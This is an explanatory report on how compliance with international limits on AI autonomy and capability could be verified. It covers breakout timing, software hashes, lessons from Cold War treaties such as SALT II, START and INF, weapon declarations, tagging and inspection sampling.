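# Verifying compliance with AI capability or autonomy limits in international agreements

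## Limits on AI in international agreements and the problem of checking software

Arms control agreements have mostly limited objects that can be counted, such as missiles, warheads and stocks of nerve agent. For more than a decade, governments have also discussed limits on artificial intelligence, which is largely software. Proposals include two kinds of limit. An *autonomy limit* specifies which decisions a system may not take without a human, such as a rule that no weapon may attack unless a person has ordered that particular attack. A *capability limit* restricts how capable an AI system may be, or how much computing power (*compute*) goes into building or running it, such as a ban on building any AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A state can violate one kind of limit while complying with the other. For example, a cheap drone that attacks any heat source on its own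 violates the autonomy limit, even if its computer is no more powerful than a phone's. A data centre running the most capable models may have no connection to weapons at all.

Governments that accept such a limit will want to know whether the others are keeping it. In arms control, finding this out is called *verification*. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the term as UN bodies do, as collecting and weighing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. That judgement may fall well short of proof. Computer scientists use the same word for analysing whether a program behaves as expected. Arms control inspectors may borrow methods from computer science, but they have to judge the conduct of a state.

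### How much verification has to catch

Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and resources can find some way to deceive inspectors, and concludes that verification is imperfect but still worth having. The usual standard for effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense who negotiated with the Soviet Union over medium-range nuclear missiles in the early 1980s. He considered verification effective if, whenever the other side exceeds the treaty's limits in a "militarily significant way", a country can "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit.

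The test comes down to a comparison of times:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

*Breakout*, the rapid move from compliance to violation, can take much less time when it requires only a change of software. Suppose a state needs 200 forbidden missiles to make a military difference, and its one factory can produce ten a month. Breakout then takes twenty months. Inspectors who visit the factory every three months would see the production line within three months, leaving the other side at least seventeen months to build missiles of its own, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. Now suppose the state owns 2,000 drones that the treaty allows, and would violate it only by running a different program on them. If technicians can load that program onto 500 drones a day, breakout takes four days. Visits every three months would be too infrequent to catch this in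 time, and the technicians could restore the permitted program in another four days, before the next visit.

Under Nitze's test, inspectors only have to find "militarily significant" violations, so they could miss one drone with the wrong program because it would not change the balance of power. That standard is sensible for large arsenals and probably for capability limits. It suits autonomy limits less well, because much of the case for them is humanitarian. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the first public warnings, between 2010 and 2013, to UN special rapporteurs on unlawful killings and to civil society groups such as Human Rights Watch, all of whom were concerned with the law of war and human rights. From that standpoint, a single machine that kills the wrong people on its own is the harm the rule exists to prevent, even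 if it does not affect the course of a war.

Verification can be useful even when it fails Nitze's test. Mittelsteadt gives deterrence as a second purpose, since a government may decide not to cheat if it cannot be sure of escaping detection. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much detection would harm the government and how likely detection really is.

### The same weapon with different software

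An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A *remotely operated weapon* has no crew on board, but a human operator at a distance orders each attack. Military writers say a human is *in the loop* if a person must order each attack, and *on the loop* if the machine attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because of distraction or a broken radio link, a weapon with a human on the loop will still attack, while one with a human in the loop will not.

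Some weapons can operate either with or without human approval for each firing. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, defends against incoming missiles. In manual mode, the system finds and tracks the threat, but a sailor has to press a button before it fires. In automatic mode, it also fires on its own. The automatic mode exists because a missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives about seventeen seconds after the radar picks it up five kilometres away. The gun, radar and ammunition are identical in both modes, so an inspector who photographed and measured every part of the mount could not tell which mode the crew had used or would use next.

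Few governments want to ban ships from shooting down missiles, so the Phalanx is in some ways an easy case. Small attack drones are harder. An operator typically flies one by watching its camera feed, and jamming tends to cut the radio link just as the drone gets close. Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the screen and the drone's computer follows it over the final stretch without a radio link. A human has chosen the target, so this satisfies a rule that a human must order each attack. But the same camera, processor and motors can also be used with a program that searches for vehicles and dives at the first one it recognises, so a permitted drone and a forbidden one may have identical hardware.

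In both cases, compliance depends on a *configurable setting*, a part of a system's behaviour that its owner can change through software with no visible physical change. The setting may be a switch on a console, a stored value or a whole new program. Past arms control agreements usually handled convertible weapons by tying the limit to a physical feature that an inspector could see, but a system with a configurable setting may have no such feature.

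Mittelsteadt lists several obstacles to the obvious remedy, inspecting the software. AI runs invisibly, and no standard set of parts identifies a machine as AI-controlled, since every modern weapon contains sensors, radio links and chips. The code is long, and even gifted engineers may be unable to read code produced by machine learning. States also guard their code closely because rivals could learn from it. Many experts have concluded that inspection is all-or-nothing, because an inspector who has not seen all the software cannot rule out that some unseen part controls the trigger, and no government will show all of it. Mittelsteadt disagrees, arguing that inspectors could examine only the subsystems that matter, such as those that release the weapon. Even if that is right, inspectors would learn only what the software was like on the day of their visit.

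### Models, weights and hashes

The parts of AI software that engineers find hardest to read are mostly numbers. An AI *model* is a program that uses a large set of numbers, its *weights*, to turn an input, such as an image or a question, into an output. *Training* sets the weights. A computer gives the model many examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. *Running* the model means applying the finished weights to new inputs.

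A toy model with two weights shows how much can hang on them. Let it score objects in a heat-sensing camera as

score = 0.2 × length in metres + 0.05 × degrees warmer than the surroundings

and report a vehicle whenever the score exceeds 1.5. A truck six metres long and 20 degrees warmer than the road scores 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2, and the model reports it. A person 1.8 metres tall and 12 degrees warmer scores 0.36 + 0.6 = 0.96, and the model passes over them. Change the second weight from 0.05 to 0.15 and the person scores 0.36 + 1.8 = 2.16. One number has changed, and a drone that attacks whatever the model reports would now attack people. With two weights anybody can see this by inspection. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, no single one of which means anything to a reader.

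Weights are also easy to move. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training a model of that size occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity, while running one copy afterwards takes a small fraction of that equipment. Proposals for capability limits therefore often focus on compute, since inspectors can count physical things like chips and power lines. Once training is over, the owner can copy the weights, train them a little further, or change the instructions and filters around the model. The weights, instructions and filters are all configurable settings in the same sense as a drone's targeting program.

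Many verification proposals check files without reading them by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The widely used method SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. The code for a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Even the smallest change to a file gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code or to work back from the code to the contents. A state could therefore include the hash of its approved drone software in its *declaration*, the formal statement of what it holds, while keeping the software secret. An inspector who later calculates the same hash from the file in a drone knows that the file is identical to the declared one. Mittelsteadt recommends hashing so that inspectors have a record to check a system against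 over the years.

Hashing does not hide a file's contents when there are only a few possibilities. If a settings file can contain only "manual" or "automatic", anyone can hash both versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this. Other limits of hashing are harder to remove. A harmless bug fix changes the hash as completely as a forbidden targeting mode does. A match shows that two files are the same, but not whether the declared software keeps a human in the loop or whether the drone runs it.

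### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

The longest-running talks on autonomy limits take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 agreement that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its parties began holding expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a standing group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2019, as Blanchard and Goussac recount, the group adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, but leave open whether a treaty should follow. In 2023 the parties asked the group for "elements of an instrument", again without settling what form it would take, and since 2024 the group's Dutch chair has revised a draft known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states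 now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations by September 2026, up from 42 a year earlier.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not open those negotiations. The 128 parties decide by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the matter. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the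 lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

The conference created no new obligation on autonomous weapons, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet. The convention also has no inspectorate. Legal form will matter too, because governments that will accept only voluntary norms are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to check compliance, especially while older treaties with verification provisions are lapsing.

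The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly on AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same two measures, but used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI), instead of AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the channel is meant to give prompt warning of serious incidents involving either side's models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public statement explains who would staff it or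 what would follow an alert. The channel could help a government ask about a suspicious event before acting on it, but it cannot verify compliance because each side chooses what to report.

The closest the United States and China have come to an autonomy limit is an agreement between Trump and Xi at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, as described by Bessent. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes a television interview he gave the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These statements describe different rules. The first and broadest seems to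 require a human in every decision to attack. Under the last and narrowest, a general could order an operation, release a thousand autonomous drones into it and comply in full. The word "involved" also leaves unclear whether a human must approve each action ("in the loop") or only supervise and be able to intervene ("on the loop").

China's published account gives even less detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither government has published any provision for inspections, declarations or other means of checking compliance.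 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither had explained how the understanding would work. The two governments would have to settle which of Bessent's versions they had agreed to before anyone could design a check.

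## Wording a limit so that compliance can be checked

Each of the rules Bessent described would require different evidence. If a human must take part in every military decision an AI makes, one drone attack without an order is a violation, and an investigator would need the records of that attack. If a human only has to launch each major operation, the general's written order is enough to show compliance, and nobody needs to inspect the drones. The wording of a limit therefore determines what evidence inspectors must find and how quickly a party could go from keeping the rule to breaking it.

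Five wordings, three for weapons and two for AI models, cover most of what governments and researchers have proposed. Applying them to the state from the earlier example, which has 2,000 permitted drones and technicians who can reprogram 500 a day, shows how much they differ.

### Three wordings for weapons

The bluntest wording bans all armed uncrewed vehicles, whether a human or a computer decides to fire. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, call such a ban "straightforward to verify". Most of these vehicles have no room for a crew, so an inspector walking through a hangar can tell them from piloted ones without asking about software. A state that has given up its large armed drones would need months or years to build new ones. But drones in 2013 were mostly large, and soldiers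 in Ukraine have since turned small camera drones into bombers by attaching a grenade and a release hook, which takes less than an hour. Even this ban could therefore be violated quickly with small, cheap drones, and it would require governments to give up a weapon that many now consider essential.

A narrower ban would cover only weapons able to attack autonomously. How inspectors could check compliance depends on what "able" means. If it means that the forbidden program is installed, inspectors have to show that it is nowhere in the weapon's software. Gubrud and Altmann consider this "virtually impossible", and too intrusive for governments to accept. Breakout may take only the flip of a switch, and in the example it takes four days. If "able" means that the hardware would suffice once someone loaded the program, inspectors can tell by opening the drone and looking at its parts. But the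 ban would then cover nearly every drone with a camera and a modern processor, making it almost as broad as the blunt ban.

Gubrud and Altmann add that powerful autonomous weapons need long development and testing under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. This is a fair point about swarms built to attack warships or air defences, but it is weaker for small drones with terminal guidance. Under the US definition that Gubrud and Altmann cite, a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets by itself, then carry out the attack after a "go" signal. A manufacturer could test all of those functions openly with an operator pressing "go" each time, and remove the operator later.

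Any ban on an ability also needs exceptions. Mines, proximity fuses and heat-seeking missiles act without a human once in place or in flight, but Gubrud and Altmann would exempt them by listing them as merely automatic. They would also exempt systems that intercept incoming shells and missiles too fast for human reactions, as long as the system protects a place or vehicle with people in it, operates under human supervision and never attacks people. Inspectors could check part of this by sight, such as whether a Phalanx gun is on a crewed ship, where it would qualify, or on an uncrewed boat.

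The remaining wording for weapons requires a human to order each attack. This duty applies to events, so inspectors no longer have to prove that a program does not exist. Instead, they check whether a person ordered a particular attack, using records that the state has kept and sealed against tampering. The drawback is that the state could keep an autonomous program on all 2,000 drones for years without violating the duty, so inspectors would have no violation to detect until the first autonomous attack.

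A binding obligation to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force is hard to word. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) explains that it requires new diplomatic language. An inspector also cannot measure how meaningful an operator's control was. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons makes the operator's "selection" of a target the decisive step, but Gubrud and Altmann object that the directive does not explain what selecting involves. It could mean moving a cursor over the target's image, or only saying "Go" when a single group of targets is in view.

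Suppose an operator sees a column of forty trucks and presses a button once, and forty drones attack. If the rule lets a human select "a specific group of targets", as the directive does, the records show a permitted attack. If the rule requires a human to order each use of force, the same records show thirty-nine attacks without an order. Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring an unmistakable action to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack, because an inspector can count those actions.

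### Two wordings for AI models

A cap on training compute limits one input to an AI model rather than what the finished model can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, some of which specify a compute threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs. Inspectors would look for chips, buildings and electricity use, and then for evidence of what the chips had been used for. Training a forbidden model would take a state weeks or months, or longer if it first had to obtain enough chips.

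*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-grade material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both are rare and emit radiation. Chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, but they emit nothing so distinctive, and the compute needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. Baker notes that a threshold would ideally change to keep up. If better methods halved the requirement every year, a model trained just under a fixed cap of 10^26 operations would, after three years, match one that needed 8 × 10^26 operations when the treaty began. A treaty therefore needs a procedure for lowering the cap. Without one, the cap will eventually restrain little, even if inspectors can check compliance accurately.

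A cap on tested capability addresses the danger directly. Baker's example is a rule that training must stop once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective benchmark. Inspectors would check a test score, so the rule has to specify the test, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10). Whether it exceeds a 50% cap therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, which negotiators might leave to an annex.

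Even with precise wording, measurement is uncertain. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods concludes that evaluating the most advanced AI systems remains difficult, though testing might catch up if an agreement slowed development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that rules in the EU, the United States and China already include self-reporting, but argues that this cannot replace outside checks. Breakout can also be fast, because a little more training or better tools may push a model over the cap without any new chips.

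| Wording | What an inspector looks for | Time to break out |
|---|---|---|
| No armed uncrewed vehicles | Armed vehicles with no room for a crew | Months or years for large aircraft, under an hour for a small drone |
| No weapons able to attack autonomously | A forbidden program, or hardware that could run it | Four days for 2,000 drones if the program is ready |
| A human must order each attack | A recorded order before each attack | No warning: the first autonomous attack is the violation |
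| A cap on training compute | Chips, electricity use and evidence of what the chips did | Weeks or months with existing chips, longer without |
| A cap on tested capability | A score on an agreed test | Possibly hours or days, through new tools or further training |

### How earlier treaties handled convertible weapons

Cold War negotiators also had to limit weapons that could switch between a permitted and a forbidden role. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. Neither country ratified it, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as *national technical means*, so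 a limit worked only if each side could use them to distinguish limited objects from permitted ones.

Aircraft were a problem because the same airframe can serve as a bomber or a tanker. The treaty addressed this by requiring "functionally related observable differences", according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was left out of the count only if it had visible features indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The Soviet Union had six months to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such features.

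The parties accepted a weaker requirement for bombers already in service. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from one that carried them, so the US Air Force added curved fairings to the wings of the missile carriers. Analysts could then tell the two groups apart in satellite images, but the fairings had no role in firing the missiles and did nothing to slow the conversion of other B-52s into missile carriers.

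Some weapons offered no useful visible difference. According to a negotiating history published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the two sides disagreed over whether a Soviet bomber known in the West as Backfire should count as a heavy bomber. SALT II eventually left it out, and the Soviet side promised in writing not to give it intercontinental range. Cruise missiles were just as contentious. The foreword to Huisken's monograph on them explains that neither outside inspection nor test flights reliably reveal a cruise missile's range and type of warhead.

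The negotiators classified missiles by how they had been tested. Once a party had flown a cruise missile more than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. They applied the same principle to missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union had tested its RS-18 both with a single warhead and with several, so every RS-18 launcher counted towards the stricter limit on multiple-warhead missiles. The treaty also covered early drones. An unarmed pilotless aircraft did not count as a cruise missile if it looked different from one, and neither side could convert such aircraft into long-range cruise missiles.

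The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended counting by type to warheads. It assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, so fifty of them counted as 500 warheads even if each carried only six. The assigned number could be lower than the most a missile could carry. SALT II recorded that the United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and START counted it as three. Bombers without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead each, although they could carry many bombs. These rules made the totals easy to check, but the totals could be well above or below the real numbers of warheads.

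New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile and allowed the parties to remove launchers and bombers from the count by converting them. The United States met the limits partly by converting 56 submarine launch tubes for Trident missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. Russia's foreign ministry complained, TASS reported, that the United States had unilaterally excluded these from the count and that Russia could not confirm the results of the conversions.

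In MPR News' *Russian official* (2019), Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov warned that the converted systems could carry 1,286 warheads "in the worst-case scenario". Loading eight warheads on each Trident and twenty cruise missiles on each bomber gives nearly the same total: 56 × 8 + 41 × 20 = 1,268. But under New START, each bomber counted as one warhead, so the same systems would add only 448 + 41 = 489. In an interview reported by Interfax, Ryabkov put the potential at up to 2,000.

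The United States maintained that its conversions were enough to take the systems out of the count, though it apparently did not claim they were permanent. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018), an analysis on a specialist website, says that the United States, as its author understands it, did not dispute that the tubes could be converted back. Converting them back would mean replacing a gas generator and unbolting a cover. The author thought the United States should fill the tubes with concrete, or do something similar, if it wanted to exclude them from the count. Bombers were a harder case because their conversion mostly involved a socket for connecting a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism.

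The complaint had some basis, because bolts and sockets do little to prevent reconversion if policy changes. By July 2024, reporters were asking Ryabkov about a possible reconversion of the B-52Hs, according to TASS's *Russia assumes US will continue nuclear escalation, to plan accordingly* (2024). Russia had suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026).

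Software became part of a dispute under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles on ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2016) explains. The United States later built the Aegis Ashore missile defence site in Romania, using a launcher based on the Mk 41 from its warships. At sea, the Mk 41 can fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which would be illegal on land. Russian analysts therefore argued that the site gave the United States a land-based cruise missile launcher, according to Russia Matters.

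The US State Department replied in December 2017 that Aegis Ashore "lacks the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" to launch Tomahawks, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*. The fuller reply in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* adds that the land-based launcher differed from the naval one, although the two shared some structural parts, and that the basing agreements with Romania and Poland documented its defensive purpose. The Federation of American Scientists considers Russia's legal case weak because, on its reading, a launcher violated the treaty only after it had launched a banned missile from land, which no Mk 41 had done while the treaty was in force.

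Russia was not convinced, and it had no right to inspect the site because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Later that month it fired a variant of the Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land, though a Pentagon spokesperson told Jane's that the system tested was not the same as Aegis Ashore. The launch shows that a Mk 41 on land could fire a Tomahawk with the right equipment, which was close to what Russia had feared, but it does not show that the Romanian site could have done so. In effect, the American legal case applied a limit worded around what the launcher had done, while the Russian complaint applied one worded around what it could be made to do.

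### Three drafting options

Negotiators of an AI limit can borrow three approaches from these treaties. One is to count every weapon that could operate autonomously as autonomous. Inspectors can then ignore the software, but the limit also covers many weapons that their owners don't intend to use autonomously. If a treaty allowed 500 autonomous drones and counted every drone with a suitable camera and processor, a state with 2,000 such drones would have to scrap 1,500, even if a human operated every one.

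A milder version, based on SALT II, would count all drones of a type once any of them has attacked autonomously in a test. That requires a definition of "type". The SALT II negotiators treated a long-range missile as new if, among other things, its length, diameter or launch weight differed by more than 5%. Software has no comparable measure, so the treaty would have to define the type by hardware. A state could also avoid triggering the rule by testing its program in simulation.

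Another approach is to require a visible physical difference between permitted and prohibited systems. Permitted drones might, for example, have no processor powerful enough to recognise targets. Their owner would lose terminal guidance and the protection it gives against jamming. The difference also has to be hard to reverse. Suppose 50 technicians each work ten hours a day. If fitting a new processor board takes half an hour, they can convert all 2,000 drones in two days. If the drone is designed so that the job takes eight hours, they need 32 days, and an inspector who visits every two weeks will find the work less than half finished. A satellite could see the fairings on a B-52, but somebody has to open a drone to see its processor, so this approach depends on inspectors being allowed in.

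The third approach is to regulate the act instead of the object, for example by requiring humans to order each attack. States could keep their drones and withhold most of their software secrets, but they would get no warning of a violation, and the evidence would come mainly from records held by the accused government. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though neither ban has any compliance measures. However, those weapons offer little military advantage, while autonomy may offer a great deal.

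Gubrud and Altmann's proposal combines two of these approaches. Parties would give up weapons capable of autonomous attack, and would also ensure that a responsible human selects the target and decides to attack each time. Inspectors cannot reliably check the first promise, so most of the verification would concern the second. Gubrud and Altmann believe that transparency measures, inspections, technical safeguards and investigations would suffice for weapons used against people and non-strategic military targets, but they accept that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger measures. This distinction makes sense because investigating an attack afterwards can support a humanitarian rule but does little for a country that has just lost its air defences to a surprise attack.

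### From policy goals to checkable claims

The same drafting problem arises for AI models. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. It describes three complementary approaches. Broadly, oversight-based checks get their evidence from people with access, such as auditors; proof-based checks from mathematical methods, such as cryptography; and infrastructure-based checks from the chips and data centres themselves.

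In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo gives the example of a claim that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training". Inference means running a finished model. A treaty text would need more detail. If the goal is to stop the training of more dangerous models, a party might claim that the 20,000 chips at a named site ran only finished models from 1 March to 31 May. Evidence of a single training run in April would prove that claim false. An auditor could check the claim against the operator's logs, and equipment at the site could record whether the chips exchanged data in the patterns typical of training.

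But the claim could be true and the goal could still fail, because the party might be training a model at another site. The party would also have to claim that it has declared all its large data centres, which is much harder to check.

The Shenzhen understanding could be reworded in the same way. "Humans should always be involved" might become a claim that every attack by a registered type of drone during a given period followed an order from an identified operator, who had seen the target within the previous minute. This claim also leaves a gap, since it does not cover drones the state never registered.

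Governments may also resist the checks themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that rules for data centres appear verifiable, while detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face severe political challenges. A large data centre stays in one place and needs a conspicuous electricity supply. Drones are small, numerous and easy to move, and the records that would show who ordered an attack would also reveal how an army fights. Even for AI models, Shih and colleagues caution that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

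## Declaring and counting weapons and chips

Inspectors need a register of drones before they can check a claim about every drone on it. Most arms control agreements with inspections therefore begin with each party declaring what it holds and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. This works well for tanks and missiles, because a tank above the limit is a violation however its crew uses it. It is not enough for limits on autonomy, because a declared drone at the correct base can still be running prohibited software.

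### What a declaration would contain

Two European agreements offer models for declaring weapons. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed to exchange information every year on the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their forces in Europe. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and similar equipment. Its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required each party to give the names and coordinates of its permanent storage sites and the numbers and types of weapons at each. Under the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), the parties also agreed on lists of equipment types and on procedures for exchanging technical data and photographs, so that inspectors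 could identify what they saw.

The information exchange under the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty also covered some equipment outside the treaty's limits, such as "look-alikes" of armoured personnel carriers. Under an autonomy limit, a state would likewise have to list its remotely operated drones as well as any autonomous weapons the treaty allows, because the same machine may serve as either. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) recommends declaring remotely operated weapons on the model of the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document, with photographs of each type, and also declaring each type's size.

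Drone makers may change a model within months, so the list of types would need frequent revision. According to the OSCE, the 2011 Vienna Document allows states to demonstrate new types of major weapons before formally deploying them. A similar rule would help inspectors keep up with new models.

Control stations and software versions should also be on the list. If a state declares 2,000 drones and 100 control stations, each able to fly one drone at a time, it would need to explain an attack by 400 drones at once. A complete entry might list 2,000 drones of one type, each 45 centimetres across and weighing 3 kilograms, with 1,200 at a northern base and 800 at a southern one. It might also list the 100 control stations and software version 3.2 with its hash. An inspector can see, measure or count everything in that entry except the software.

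An entry for an AI chip would be shorter, listing its model, serial number, owner and location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests a central chip registry to complement remote location checks. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chips come through a narrow supply chain that is easier to secure.

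Governments may object that declaring their bases would give enemies a list of targets, though Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. An army at war is unlikely to disclose all its drone depots. It could give inspectors a hash of each entry in its list of depots, with a long random string added to the entry before hashing to prevent guessing, and reveal only the entries they pick. The hashes would stop the army from rewriting an entry after learning which ones the inspectors had picked.

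### Tags and notifications

The first declaration sets the baseline, which inspectors confirm by counting at the declared sites. After that they need a way to recognise individual items, or a state could show them the same hundred drones at two bases. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, solved this for missiles on mobile launchers by giving each missile a unique identifier. The State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the treaty, defines an identifier as a production number that never repeats. The missile's owner applied the number using its own technology and gave it to the other side.

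Tags also make violations easier to recognise. Once every permitted drone has one, a single untagged drone is evidence of a violation, even if nobody has counted the whole arsenal. But a painted number is easy to copy onto a second drone. Inspectors could guard against copies by checking several bases on the same day, or by using tags that are hard to reproduce, such as a glitter varnish whose random pattern they photograph.

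The owner then has to report changes. START's *Notification Protocol*, as published by the State Department, generally gave the parties five days after a change to report what had changed, where and when, and the identifier of any mobile missile involved. New START kept the same basic structure. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes a database listing the numbers, types and locations of items, notifications about those items, and inspections to confirm the data.

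A five-day notification deadline was fast enough for missiles, but the technicians in the earlier example can reprogram all 2,000 drones in four days. Even an honest notification of a software change could therefore arrive after breakout was complete.

Combat also makes small drones harder to count, because armies use them up like ammunition. Suppose a state makes 10,000 a month and reports losing 9,500. If 5% of those reported losses are false, 475 drones go uncounted every month, or 5,700 a year. Inspectors can't check the losses by recovering wreckage from a front line.

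Data exchanges also last only as long as both sides want them to. Russia stopped facilitating American inspections in 2022 and stopped sending notifications and data updates after suspending New START in February 2023, according to the State Department (2025). The United States responded by withholding its own twice-yearly data update and notifications, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Each side could still count missile silos with satellites and other national technical means, but these would be of little use for counting drones in a shed.

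### How many items to inspect

Inspectors can't examine everything, so they take a random sample from the declared list. If N is the number of items on the list, D the number that violate the treaty and n the number inspected, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every item in the sample happens to be a permitted one.

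If 20 of 1,000 declared drones are running a forbidden program, inspecting 50 gives a 64.5% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and inspecting about 140 gives a 95% chance. The number needed rises steeply as violations become rarer. For the same 95% chance, inspectors need to check about 450 drones if five are in violation and 950 if only one is. Sampling therefore suits a rule meant to prevent militarily significant violations much better than a humanitarian rule under which a single machine matters.

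A large inventory doesn't require many more inspections than a small one, because the chance of finding a violation depends mainly on the share of items that violate the rule. If 2% of a million drones violate it, inspecting about 150 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Inspectors have to spread the sample across the whole list. CFE inspectors visited units and sites, which the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* calls "objects of verification". Suppose the 1,000 drones are divided equally among 50 bases and all 20 violating drones are at one of them. If inspectors choose seven bases at random and examine every drone there, they will check 140 drones but have only a 14% chance of choosing the right base. If they instead examine three drones at every base, they are certain to include a violating one, but they have to visit 50 bases instead of seven.

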